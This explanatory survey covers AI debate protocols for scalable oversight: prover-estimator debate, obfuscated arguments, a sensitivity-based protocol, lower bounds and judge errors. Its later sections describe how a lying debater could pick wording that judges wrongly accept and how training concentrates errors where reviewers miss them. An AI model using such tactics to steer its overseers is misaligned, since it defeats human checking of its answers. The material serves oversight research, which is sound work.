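Theorem 6.1 compares how much Alice can earn by being right and by being wrong. Both halves of the theorem use v ≈ 1/ρᵈ, the value of the small prize in step 1. In a ten-level tree of three-way majorities, v is about 1/58.

- Completeness: suppose the decomposition is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ of questions, and 𝒜-provable on all but a fraction γ. Then there is an honest Alice who earns about v or more, on average, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions. This holds against every Bob, however much computing power he has.
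- Soundness: for every Alice there is a Bob, whose size depends on hers, who holds her average payoff over all questions to at most v × (the fraction she answers correctly) + η. The slack η can be as small as desired if Bob computes more.

So an Alice who is always right can earn v, while one who is right on 70 per cent of questions can earn at most 0.7v + η. The soundness half requires neither stability nor 𝒜-provability, so it covers any decomposition a dishonest Alice might choose, including one full of sub-claims that nobody can answer.

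Completeness follows from the arithmetic of the worked example. Number the rounds downwards from d to 0, so that the stake in round k is 1/ρᵏ, and let eₖ be Bob's error on the claim at issue in that round. Alice always picks the sub-claim with the largest error. By stability, Bob's new probabilities can then misstate the current claim by at most ρ × eₖ₋₁, so a correct bet earns Alice at least

(eₖ − ρeₖ₋₁)/ρᵏ = eₖ/ρᵏ − eₖ₋₁/ρᵏ⁻¹.

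In the sum over all rounds, each term that Alice loses in one round is offset by a gain in the next, and the judge's verdict in round 0 offsets the last one. This leaves e_d/ρᵈ, which is Bob's error about the original question times the first stake. If Bob was right about the original question, this term is zero, but Alice then wins the prize in step 1.

### What Bob does against an obfuscated argument

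Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say where, and perhaps its author can't either. Under the older rules Bob would have to name a bug, but in prover-estimator debate he can say that the code probably fails and that each part of it is a little suspect.

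Suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which, as with the ten intervals in the factoring debate. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero. He then gives each sub-claim a 10 per cent chance of being false, and adds that exactly one is false.

If he treated the sub-claims as independent, his figures would imply a 35 per cent chance that all ten were true. That would contradict the zero he gave the main claim, and Alice could collect on the difference. He avoids this by going through the list in order and estimating the chance that each sub-claim is false if all the earlier ones are true. That chance is 1 in 10 for the first, 1 in 9 for the second, and so on to the tenth, which must be false if the other nine are true. These probabilities give the main claim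 no chance of being true, which matches his estimate of zero.

Now Alice has to pick a sub-claim and bet. If she says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses are reversed and the average is still zero. If she splits the sub-claim into ten more in the same way, Bob gives each of those a 1 per cent chance of being false, and her average gain is again zero. She can't exploit Bob's ignorance of where the flaw is, because she doesn't know either.

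Bob can say the same things about a sound argument. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and Alice knows it. Bob still insists that one of them is false. Alice bets "too low" and is right every time, but after three levels, Bob's error on the last claim is only 0.001. An honest Alice therefore averages 0.001 more than a dishonest one, who averages zero. This matches the theorem, since ρ is 10 and 1/ρ³ is 0.001. The difference is just as small when Bob guesses which sub-claim to attack, so prover-estimator debate gains nothing over guessing when arguments are delicate.

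For the pull request, Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that, in practice, Alice has to supply good test coverage. Bob may doubt that any one test shows much, but many overlapping tests can still make it likely that the code works.

### Why a good enough Bob exists

In the example, Bob knew that exactly one sub-claim was false and that Alice couldn't tell which. The general proof has to produce a Bob for every possible Alice, including one who has hunches about only some sub-claims. This Bob needs only probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth, not knowledge of the truth itself.

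A test takes a set of sub-claims and answers to them, and gives a score. The answers are either the true ones or a random draw from Bob's probabilities. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, up to δ, if the average score differs by less than δ between the two cases for every test that can be built from a few calls to Alice. The payoff in each round is such a test, because it depends only on the sub-claims, the answers, Bob's probabilities and what Alice does with them. So if Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth up to δ, Alice can't earn more than a few δ per round by betting against him.

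The proof constructs Bob's probabilities as follows:

1. Start by giving every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test built from Alice whose average score on Bob's answers differs from its average score on the true answers by at least δ.
3. If there is one, shift Bob's probabilities a little in the direction that reduces the difference, and go back to step 2.
4. If there isn't one, stop.

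Suppose Alice tends to say "too low" about Bob's estimates for functions that handle dates, and is usually right. Her habit is a test that Bob's estimates fail. After the correction, he rates such functions higher, and she no longer gains anything from the habit.

This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method that makes many small corrections in response to errors. A known theorem limits how many corrections it can make before it runs out of tests, and the limit depends on q and δ but not on how hard the sub-claims are. Bob's strategy is essentially a list of these corrections, which he can apply to a new question by calling Alice a certain number of times. A circuit of limited size can therefore carry out his strategy even if the sub-claims are intractable.

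However, step 2 compares Bob's answers with the true ones, which generally take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their algorithm "cannot be run". They use it to prove that a suitable Bob exists and to limit his size, but it provides no way to find him. UK AISI suspects that any such construction needs exponential time, and has asked for a proof or a counterexample. Guan and Hou avoided this problem in their experiment by training Bob to match a stronger language model's verdicts on the sub-claims. That works for questions about a passage of text, but nobody has verdicts to train on when a sub-claim is intractable.

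The construction also assumes that Bob can call Alice, so the debaters still have to be roughly matched. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that Bob has to know what Alice knows.

### What Bob costs

The theorem limits the size of Bob's circuit to a constant times

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question and each gate of the circuit may call Alice. The powers of two arise because Bob has to keep a probability for every combination of answers to the q sub-claims. Three sub-claims have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024. For q = 3, the factor q × 2^(3q) is 1,536. For q = 10, it is about 10.7 billion, or seven million times as much. The protocol is therefore only meant for narrow decompositions, with q fixed at a small number.

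The slack η can increase the number of calls to Alice even more. It has to be well below v, or it will hide the difference between a truthful Alice and a dishonest one. In the tree with three sub-claims per claim and ten levels, v is about 1/58. If η is 1 per cent of v, then 1/η² is about 33 million. For a question of 10,000 bits, the full formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ calls to Alice, ignoring the constant. The tree has only 59,049 claims at the bottom, so Bob would need far less computation to go through all of them, as he does in doubly-efficient debate.

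Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their protocol as a polynomial improvement over searching the tree, but this applies only to very large trees. In this example, each extra level multiplies Bob's computation by about 1.5² = 2.25 and the size of the tree by 3. With the figures above, Bob's computation falls below the size of the tree at a depth of about 123, when there are more than 10⁵⁸ claims at the bottom. If one of the three pieces of evidence is false at each level, ρ is 2, so Bob's computation grows fourfold per level and never falls below the size of the tree.

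These are upper limits from a general proof, and a trained Bob might do well with far less computing. But the theorem doesn't help justify any particular amount of computing for Bob. The saving in human effort is better supported, since each debate still ends with one small question to the judge.

### Correct on most questions

Theorem 6.2 turns the two payoff bounds into a statement about accuracy. It uses the idea of a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other replies as well as possible. Alice has to be the one who commits, because the construction of Bob starts from a fixed Alice. (Whether training can reach such an equilibrium is a question for a later section.)

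If the decomposition is stable and 𝒜-provable on nearly all questions, and the players are close to an equilibrium in which Alice leads, then Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly. The parameter ε sets how close to equilibrium the players must be, and Bob's slack η must shrink with it. With ε at 1 per cent, Alice is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

At equilibrium, Alice's reward is nearly as high as the honest strategy's, which is about v. Against a good Bob, her reward is at most v times her accuracy, plus a little slack, so her accuracy must be close to 1.

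The theorem limits Alice's average error over the mix of questions the debaters train on, so her errors could all be in one subject. If 4 per cent of the questions concern cryptography, she could be wrong about every one of them and still satisfy the theorem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can tell whether training has succeeded by looking at Alice's average payoff. A payoff well below v means that she is often wrong or that her arguments are unstable. A high payoff shows that she is accurate, but only if Bob is playing nearly as well as he could, because she could also score highly against a badly trained Bob.

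### The error in the 2025 theorem

The 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that a sub-claim is true given the answers to the ones before it. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each sub-claim is true on its own. Chen, Li and Xun, who were not authors of the original paper, found and fixed the error.

The three pieces of evidence show how much the choice matters. Suppose Bob must give each piece at most a 10 per cent chance of being false, whatever the answers to the earlier pieces. Then the majority fails at most 2.8 per cent of the time, because at least two pieces have to be false, and each is unlikely to be false even if an earlier one was. But if only the marginal probabilities have to stay within 10 per cent, Bob can make the pieces fail in pairs, and the majority fails 15 per cent of the time.

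The conditional definition was too strong because Alice can't enforce it. The verifier draws one set of answers, and Alice sees what Bob says about each sub-claim given the answers drawn before it. If every sub-claim comes out true in the draw, she doesn't learn what Bob would have said after a false one, so he can hide his largest errors in those cases.

In their post, Brown-Cohen and Irving had explained stability by saying that if Bob believes each sub-claim with 90 per cent probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95 per cent. This is impossible under the corrected definition, because Bob can always say there is a 10 per cent chance that all the evidence fails together, which leaves him 90 per cent sure of each piece and only 90 per cent sure of the conclusion. So ρ can't be less than 1 unless no change to the answers could affect the conclusion.

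The repair changed the protocol as well as the definition. The 2025 rules multiplied the stakes by 8/ε in each round, which is 80 if ε is 0.1. The corrected rules multiply them by ρ. For stable arguments, this gives Alice a much larger guaranteed payoff, because over ten rounds the stakes grow by a factor of about 58 if ρ is 1.5, compared with about 10¹⁹ under the 2025 rules. In exchange, the exponential factor in Bob's computation rose from 2^(2q) to 2^(3q), and the guaranteed accuracy fell from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 5ε.

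The correction also undermines a method for making arguments stable. The 2025 version proved that if every human judgement in an argument has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, majority votes over that evidence produce a stable decomposition. The method goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. It works when errors are independent, but the corrected definition lets Bob correlate his doubts in any way he likes, and the votes then make stability slightly worse. An argument with ten required steps has a ρ of 10. If Alice backs each step with three checks and a majority vote, ρ rises to 15, and with a very large number of checks per step, it approaches 20. Evidence helps if it supports the conclusion directly, so that no single step is essential, but adding checks to each step leaves every step essential.

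The recipe already had a practical problem. Twenty studies that used the same faulty dataset look like twenty pieces of evidence, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that no number of questions to the judge could establish that the studies are independent. The corrected theorem doesn't require Bob's doubts to be independent, but someone still has to agree that a majority of the studies would settle the matter, which is a bad rule if they all share a flaw.

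### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Beth Barnes, who led the human experiments in which obfuscated arguments appeared, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But Barnes called the paper's title a bit misleading and did not think the work should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

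Barnes thinks the problem was always completeness, meaning how to reject obfuscated arguments without also rejecting honest ones that are long and delicate. Prover-estimator debate rejects both, and Barnes says it doesn't solve the examples in the original 2020 report.

Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, asked whether this was only because Barnes already understood that completeness was the issue. Pfau thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would have learned something significant from the result. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and said the team wanted to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscation, because most debate experiments after the 2020 work had been too weak to detect it.

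Barnes sees two ways debate could still work. One is that obfuscation is rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because there is usually a short, stable argument for anything the debaters know. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But some knowledge has no short supporting argument. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without parallel texts has no compact evidence for a given translation. The other possibility is a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. A mathematician can often tell at once that a lemma in a long proof is false. An argument whose flaws would be this easy to spot deserves trust even if it is long and every step is essential.

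Brown-Cohen and Irving reply that the protocol needs stability "for usefulness, but not for safety". If Alice can't find a stable argument, she doesn't earn her reward, and the overseer loses a correct answer but doesn't accept a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a protocol has to reject unstable arguments because it has no way to separate true ones from false ones. They also argue that Alice needs to find only one stable argument among many unstable ones.

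This is right about what a dishonest Alice can earn, but a safe system requires more. On a question with no stable argument, an honest Alice may also earn almost nothing, so training gives her little reason to prefer the truth. UK AISI similarly points out that the current theorems would allow the debate to output anything on problems with no perfect answer. The overseer can avoid being misled only by discarding the answers to such questions, and Alice's average payoff doesn't show which questions they are.

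UK AISI expects most real computations to include at least one unstable point. For instance, before presenting several lines of evidence, Alice may have to spell out what the question means, and if she gets that wrong, none of the evidence matters. The 2025 theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, already knows the right answer at these points, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It suggests looking for a weaker form of stability that would rule out deliberate mistakes but tolerate accidental ones, reasoning that an accidental mistake is less likely to fall where it does the most damage.

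## Choosing sub-claims by how much the answer depends on them

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives Bob a much simpler job, with no probabilities to estimate. He looks at how Alice's answer depends on her sub-claims, then either rejects her argument as too delicate or picks one sub-claim at random, using odds he calculates from the argument's structure.

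Suppose Alice says that caffeine improves learning. There are 99 studies, and everyone has agreed to accept the claim if at least 50 of them are sound and support it. Only 49 do, so Alice has to overstate the count, but she can choose by how much. If she says 50, she has to lie about only one study, and Bob has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it by picking one of her 50 at random. If she says 66, she has to lie about at least 17 studies, and Bob's chance rises to at least 17 in 66, or about 26 per cent. She can keep her lies rare only by claiming a count close to 50, and the rules let Bob win at once if her count is too close to that threshold.

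### Measuring how delicate an argument is

The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those sub-claims would reverse her main answer. If she counts 66 studies in favour, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, because reversing those answers would leave only 49.

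*On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines block sensitivity as the largest number of sensitive blocks that have no sub-claim in common. Here the number is three, since three blocks of 17 use up 51 of the 66 studies and the remaining 15 are too few for a fourth. Fractional block sensitivity lets the blocks overlap. It gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B and makes the total weight as large as possible, on condition that the blocks containing any one sub-claim weigh at most 1 together:

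ρ = max Σ_B w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 and Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i.

If every set of 17 supporting studies gets the same weight, each study belongs to 17/66 of the sets, so the total can reach 66/17, or about 3.9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this number equals the stability parameter ρ in prover-estimator debate. In that protocol, a block is a group of sub-claims that Bob says are false together, weighted in proportion to the probability he gives that combination.

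A second calculation, called the dual, reaches the same number from the other side. It gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ and makes the total as small as possible, on condition that every sensitive block weighs at least 1:

ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

Both are linear programs, which maximise or minimise a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and their answers agree by a standard theorem. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first as packing the blocks and the second as hitting them. In the example, each of the 66 supporting studies gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get a weight of 0. Any 17 supporting studies then have a combined weight of 1, and the total for all the studies is again 66/17.

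The table compares three arguments based on 99 studies. Its last column is for a three-level debate, where each study's soundness depends on 99 pieces of evidence and each of those depends on 99 more. The pattern of answers is the same at every level.

| Alice's argument | Smallest sensitive block | ρ | Bob's minimum chance of picking a lie | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and 66 studies are in favour | 17 studies | 66/17, about 3.9 | 26 per cent | 59 |
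| A majority is enough, and 50 studies are in favour | 1 study | 50 | 2 per cent | 125,000 |
| All 99 studies are required, and all are in favour | 1 study | 99 | 1 per cent | 970,299 |

The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose the claim about caffeine also depends on a definition of "learning", so that it fails if the definition is wrong, whatever the studies show. The definition is a sensitive block by itself and gets a weight of 1. The studies keep their weights of 1/17, and ρ rises from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob now picks the definition about 20 per cent of the time and any particular study about 1.2 per cent of the time. By this measure, an argument can afford a few essential steps of this kind. (The spot-checks that Chen and colleagues use for robust computations are the special case in which every answer has the same weight.)

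### The rules

Before the debate, the parties agree on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit for ρ. The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into the answer she has already given, she loses.
3. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of her answers. If it is above the limit, she loses.
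4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, choosing sub-claim i with probability tᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. Alice now has to defend her answer to that sub-claim, and they go back to step 2.
5. After d levels, the judge answers the remaining question. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

With a limit of 4, Alice has to count at least 66 of the 99 studies in favour. If the literature splits 60 to 39, an honest Alice loses in step 3, because ρ is 60/11, or about 5.5. A loss at this step therefore shows that her argument is too delicate, not that her answer is false. The overseer could raise the limit to 6, but would then need more debates to catch a lie.

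An honest Alice wins every debate if she can find a decomposition within the limit and correctly answer all the sub-claims she presents. With three levels and 99 sub-claims per split, the whole tree contains 980,199 sub-claims, but she has to answer only 297 of them, 99 at each level.

Li and colleagues also require that, for each split, people can easily see that correct answers to the sub-claims would settle the main claim. The rules may exclude a valid split that is hard to check. The theory's count of one question to the judge per debate does not include the work of checking splits.

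### Why a random choice catches lies

Suppose Alice's main answer is false, and let B be the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly. B can't be empty, because the agreed rule turns correct answers to the sub-claims into a correct main answer. For the same reason, correcting the answers in B would reverse the main answer, so B is a sensitive block.

Bob's weights give every sensitive block a total of at least 1, and all the weights together come to at most ρ. His chance of picking a sub-claim in B is therefore at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice has to defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After d levels, the chance that she has lost or faces the judge with a false answer is at least

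(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ⁻ᵈ.

Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. His weights cover every set of lies that could have produced Alice's answer, so he has a reasonable chance of picking one of the lies Alice told. This is how the protocol handles obfuscated arguments. In the factoring debate, all ten of Alice's intervals had to be free of factors, so ρ was 10. If the limit on ρ is 4, Bob can reject that argument without knowing anything about the factors.

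With a limit of 4 and three levels, each debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so the overseer can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. A false answer has less than a 5 per cent chance of surviving 191 debates. Each debate uses one question to the judge, so this takes 191 questions, compared with 99³ = 970,299 for a full search. If all 99 sub-claims were essential at every level, the same confidence would take about 2.9 million debates, and a full search would take fewer questions.

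Rejecting Alice after one loss leaves no room for mistakes by the judge. If the judge gets 1 per cent of questions wrong, an honest Alice has only about a 15 per cent chance of winning all 191 debates. (The next section deals with such errors.)

Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is slightly too strong for Bob in a single debate, because if he knew which study Alice had lied about, he would do better to pick it. Over enough debates, though, the random strategy catches almost every false answer, so no other strategy can do much better. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas in prover-estimator debate it holds only on average.

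### When Bob can calculate the weights

The linear program has a constraint for every sensitive block. Ten sub-claims form at most 1,023 blocks, which a computer can handle instantly, but 99 sub-claims can form about 6 × 10²⁹.

Simple votes avoid this problem because the supporting sub-claims are interchangeable. If m sub-claims are true and the rule requires k, each true one gets the same weight and ρ = m/(m − k + 1). When some studies count for more than others, Bob has to calculate the weights, which standard methods can do if the studies' votes are small whole numbers. For an arbitrary rule, even deciding whether any reversal would change the answer is as hard as satisfiability. Li and colleagues call Bob's strategy efficiently computable, which is true for narrow splits and simple votes but not for every rule that is quick to apply. Since the parties choose the rule beforehand, they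 can pick one whose weights are easy to find.

Bob can sometimes justify an objection without solving the program. If the limit is 4 and Alice counts 50 studies in favour, he can name any five of them and point out that changing any one would overturn the majority.

Being able to split a claim into many sub-claims is an advantage over prover-estimator debate, where the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q) for q sub-claims. For 99 sub-claims, that factor is more than 10⁸⁹.

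### A limit on every black-box protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker, show it the whole tree of sub-claims, and let it talk to Alice as much as it likes. The checker may ask the oracle m questions. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different, there is another possible judge for whom the right answer is the opposite, yet the checker's chance of accepting changes by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker that is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time under either judge therefore needs

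m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions.

In the three-level tree with 66 of 99 sub-claims true at every split, a checker that is right 95 per cent of the time needs at least 53 questions.

The proof generalises the trick of the lone prover who altered one of 1,000 expert verdicts. For a single split, the frequencies with which the checker asks each question under the real judge add up to at most m. Suppose a sensitive block B is drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight w_B. The blocks containing any given question have a combined weight of at most 1, and all the blocks together weigh at least ρ, so the drawn block contains that question with probability at most 1/ρ. The checker therefore asks at most m/ρ questions from the drawn block on average, and at least one block must meet this bound. Reversing the judge's answers on that block reverses the right verdict, but the checker can notice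 only if it asks one of the altered questions. Repeating the choice of block at each level gives ρᵈ in place of ρ for the whole tree.

Li and colleagues call their protocol instance optimal because this bound applies to every such tree separately. An ordinary lower bound might show only that some trees are hard, so another protocol could do better on the rest. Their protocol comes within a modest factor of the minimum on each tree. However, a different argument for the same conclusion may require far less computation. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, tests whether a number is prime without searching for factors.

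The bound also counts the debaters' predictions of human answers. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same tree with one question to a real person, but only after Bob has predicted up to 970,299 answers. The theorem therefore limits how much computation the debaters can save, but the debate can still take much less human time.

The black-box assumption matters because the proof needs the altered judge to be possible. In the three-level tree, that judge could disagree with the real one on just 4,913 of the 970,299 questions. Real people's judgements follow patterns, and a protocol that used those patterns might rule such a judge out. Chen and colleagues similarly assume that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, so they need only one question. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement but think a milder relaxation of the black-box assumption might work.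 They also suggest exploiting limits on what Alice can compute, which the lower bound does not account for.

### Choosing a protocol

In the table, T is the number of steps in a fully written argument, and K measures how much small errors in human answers can change its result. The table omits constant factors, which can be very large.

| Protocol | Problems it covers | Debaters' cost | Questions to the judge | Guarantee | Equilibrium |
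|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | All of PSPACE | Can be exponential | One | Every question | Dominant strategy |
| Doubly-efficient, consistent judge | Arguments that Alice can write out in full | T log T | At most one | Every question | Dominant strategy |
| Doubly-efficient, varying judge | The same, if K is small | K²T log T | K² | Every question | Dominant strategy |
| Prover-estimator | Stable arguments whose sub-claims Alice can answer | q × 2^(3q) × n × d³/η² calls to Alice | One per debate | Average over questions | Stackelberg, with Alice committing first |
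| Sensitivity-based (October 2026) | The same as prover-estimator | Alice answers dq sub-claims and Bob solves d linear programs, per debate | One per debate, over about ρᵈ debates | Every question | Dominant strategy, over enough debates |

If Alice can write out the whole argument and the judge is consistent, doubly-efficient debate is the natural choice, because Bob can point to a single error however delicate the argument is. If the argument is too long to write out but has a low ρ, the October 2026 protocol has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate and is easier to carry out. Original debate is mainly useful for showing what would be possible without limits on computing power.

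### Arguments in which every step matters

Long mathematical proofs are often too delicate for the last two protocols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs in Lean for mathematical sub-claims and using debate only for less precise sub-claims. Alice can't lie about a sub-claim that a computer has checked, so that sub-claim drops out of the linear program. If an argument has 99 essential steps and she supplies checked proofs of 97, ρ falls from 99 to 2.

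AI systems can now write very large proofs of this kind. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If all of those theorems were essential, a single false one would break the proof, but checking one theorem at random would find it with a probability of only 1 in 29,500. Lean instead checks every theorem. A separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, so nobody had to trust Claude's wording of the theorem.

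Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). They show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies to inputs under 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor.

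A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, a processor design that is harder to model but much more widely used. Both projects work on compiled code, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate the result.

These proofs would help with the pull request, but they would not settle whether it is correct, since a program that ignores its input and exits immediately also never crashes. To prove more, someone has to state formally what the program should do, and that statement can be wrong. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes the check.

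Vempaty and colleagues measured how often such gaps occur when Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, writes programs in Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking. With an earlier team's method, the checker accepted 99.1 per cent of the solutions to one set of simple problems. Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted solutions included a guarantee tied to a separately defined specification, largely because the method's example prompt contained none. Vempaty and colleagues required such a guarantee in their own method, but 11 to 15 per cent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

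Debate could help check the specification. One counterexample, such as the list 5, 3, 7 with the answer 0, is enough to show that a specification is wrong, so a debater who claims it is wrong has an argument with a ρ of 1. The judge can quickly check the counterexample. Someone still has to find it, though, and failing to find one doesn't show that the specification is right.

A contract is a harder case because every passage may be essential and each one needs human judgement, since no proof checker can determine whether a clause gives the client what they want. Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument. If she can't, the lower bound leaves only three options: a less delicate argument for the same conclusion, a protocol that uses some known structure in human judgement, or a search of nearly the whole tree.

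## What happens when the human judge is wrong

In debate theory, the human judge can't be wrong. The correct answer is whatever the plan outputs when it runs on the judge's answers, so a judge who misreads a contract clause changes which verdict on the contract counts as correct. Real judges do make mistakes, and the harm depends on how the mistakes arise. Suppose experts are checking the caffeine studies for methodological flaws:

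- Random errors: a tired expert misreads study 417 but would probably get it right on another day.
- Fixed errors: the experts all overlook the same statistical mistake, so they are always wrong about the 20 studies that contain it.
- Steerable errors: the experts tend to trust technical language, and a debater learns to word bad evidence that way.

The main theorems cover random errors at most. The 2023 protocol for a judge whose answers vary assumes that each answer is an independent draw and that small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large one (the Lipschitz condition). The theorems about prover-estimator and sensitivity-based debate don't cover even random errors, because they assume a judge who always gives the same answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work if the judge is wrong about some subset of questions.

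### The cost of random errors

The sensitivity-based protocol is simple enough that we can calculate the effect of random errors by the judge. Li and colleagues assume a judge who makes no mistakes, so the following calculation is not theirs. It is for a sensitivity limit of 4, three levels, and a judge who has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting each final question wrong.

An honest Alice always reaches the judge with a true answer, so she loses 5 per cent of debates. If Alice is lying about the main claim, Bob's random choices lead to a false answer at least once in 64 debates, and the judge rejects it 95 per cent of the time. In the other debates she ends up defending something true and loses 5 per cent of the time, like an honest Alice. Her chance of losing is therefore at least

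(1/64) × 0.95 + (63/64) × 0.05 ≈ 6.4 per cent.

One loss no longer proves that Alice is lying, so the overseer has to count losses. Over 3,100 debates, an honest Alice loses about 155 on average, and a lying Alice loses at least 199 on average. If the overseer rejects any answer that loses more than 175, the chance of rejecting an honest answer and the chance of accepting a dishonest one are both below 5 per cent. With a perfect judge, 191 debates were enough.

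The overseer can use fewer human judgements by putting each final question to five people and taking the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time. The overseer can then run 300 debates and reject the answer at the second loss, which takes 1,500 human judgements.

The cut-off of 175 losses works only if the error rate really is 5 per cent:

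| Judge's real error rate | Average losses in 3,100 debates, honest Alice | Minimum average, lying Alice | Likely result with a cut-off of 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 93 | 139 | A lying Alice can pass |
| 5 per cent | 155 | 199 | The two are told apart |
| 7 per cent | 217 | 259 | Both fail |

### Errors on a fixed set of questions

Repeating a question doesn't help if the judge always gets it wrong. In the three-level tree of studies, where 66 of 99 sub-claims are true at every split, errors on 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 of the 970,299 final questions are enough to reverse the main answer. A judge who is right 99.5 per cent of the time could therefore make a false conclusion count as "correct", and a debater playing honestly would defend it. This happens only if the errors fall in the worst places. Errors scattered at random would average about one for every two groups of 99 questions,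 and it takes 17 in one group to overturn a majority.

Fixed errors can hurt an honest Alice even when there are too few of them to change the answer. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one of her 66 sound studies. If she counts it anyway, she loses whenever Bob picks it. If she leaves it out, she has 65 studies, and her sensitivity rises to 65/16, or about 4.06, which is over the limit. The overseer could raise the limit to allow for such errors, but each debate would then be less likely to expose a lie.

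The robust computations that Chen and colleagues study can absorb some fixed errors. Suppose a plan asks 1,000 questions, all chosen in advance, and tolerates 50 wrong answers. If the judge is wrong about 20, the output is still correct. But a lying Alice now needs only 31 answers that the judge would dispute, instead of 51, so by their formula the number of spot-checks rises from 40 to 67.

### Why repetition fails against steerable errors

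In the calculation with the 5 per cent judge, a lying Alice lost more often because the judge rejected nearly all the false answers that reached the end of a debate. But Alice writes the sub-claims, so she may be able to choose false ones that the judge is more likely to accept. If the judge accepts them half the time, the gap between her loss rate and an honest Alice's falls from 1.4 percentage points to 0.7, and it takes about 11,000 debates to tell the two apart. If the judge accepts 95 per cent of them, the loss rates are equal and no number of debates will distinguish a lying Alice from an honest one. Above 95 per cent, she wins more often by lying.

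A larger jury doesn't help if its members share the weakness. If 60 per cent of people fall for a certain wording, a majority of a 101-person jury will fall for it about 98 per cent of the time. AI judges also share errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, the best jury of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. Three judges as accurate as that one, but with independent errors, would have reached about 97 per cent.

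Training can make the problem of judge error worse, because it rewards whatever arguments win. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that optimising AI systems that do safety research concentrates their mistakes among the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

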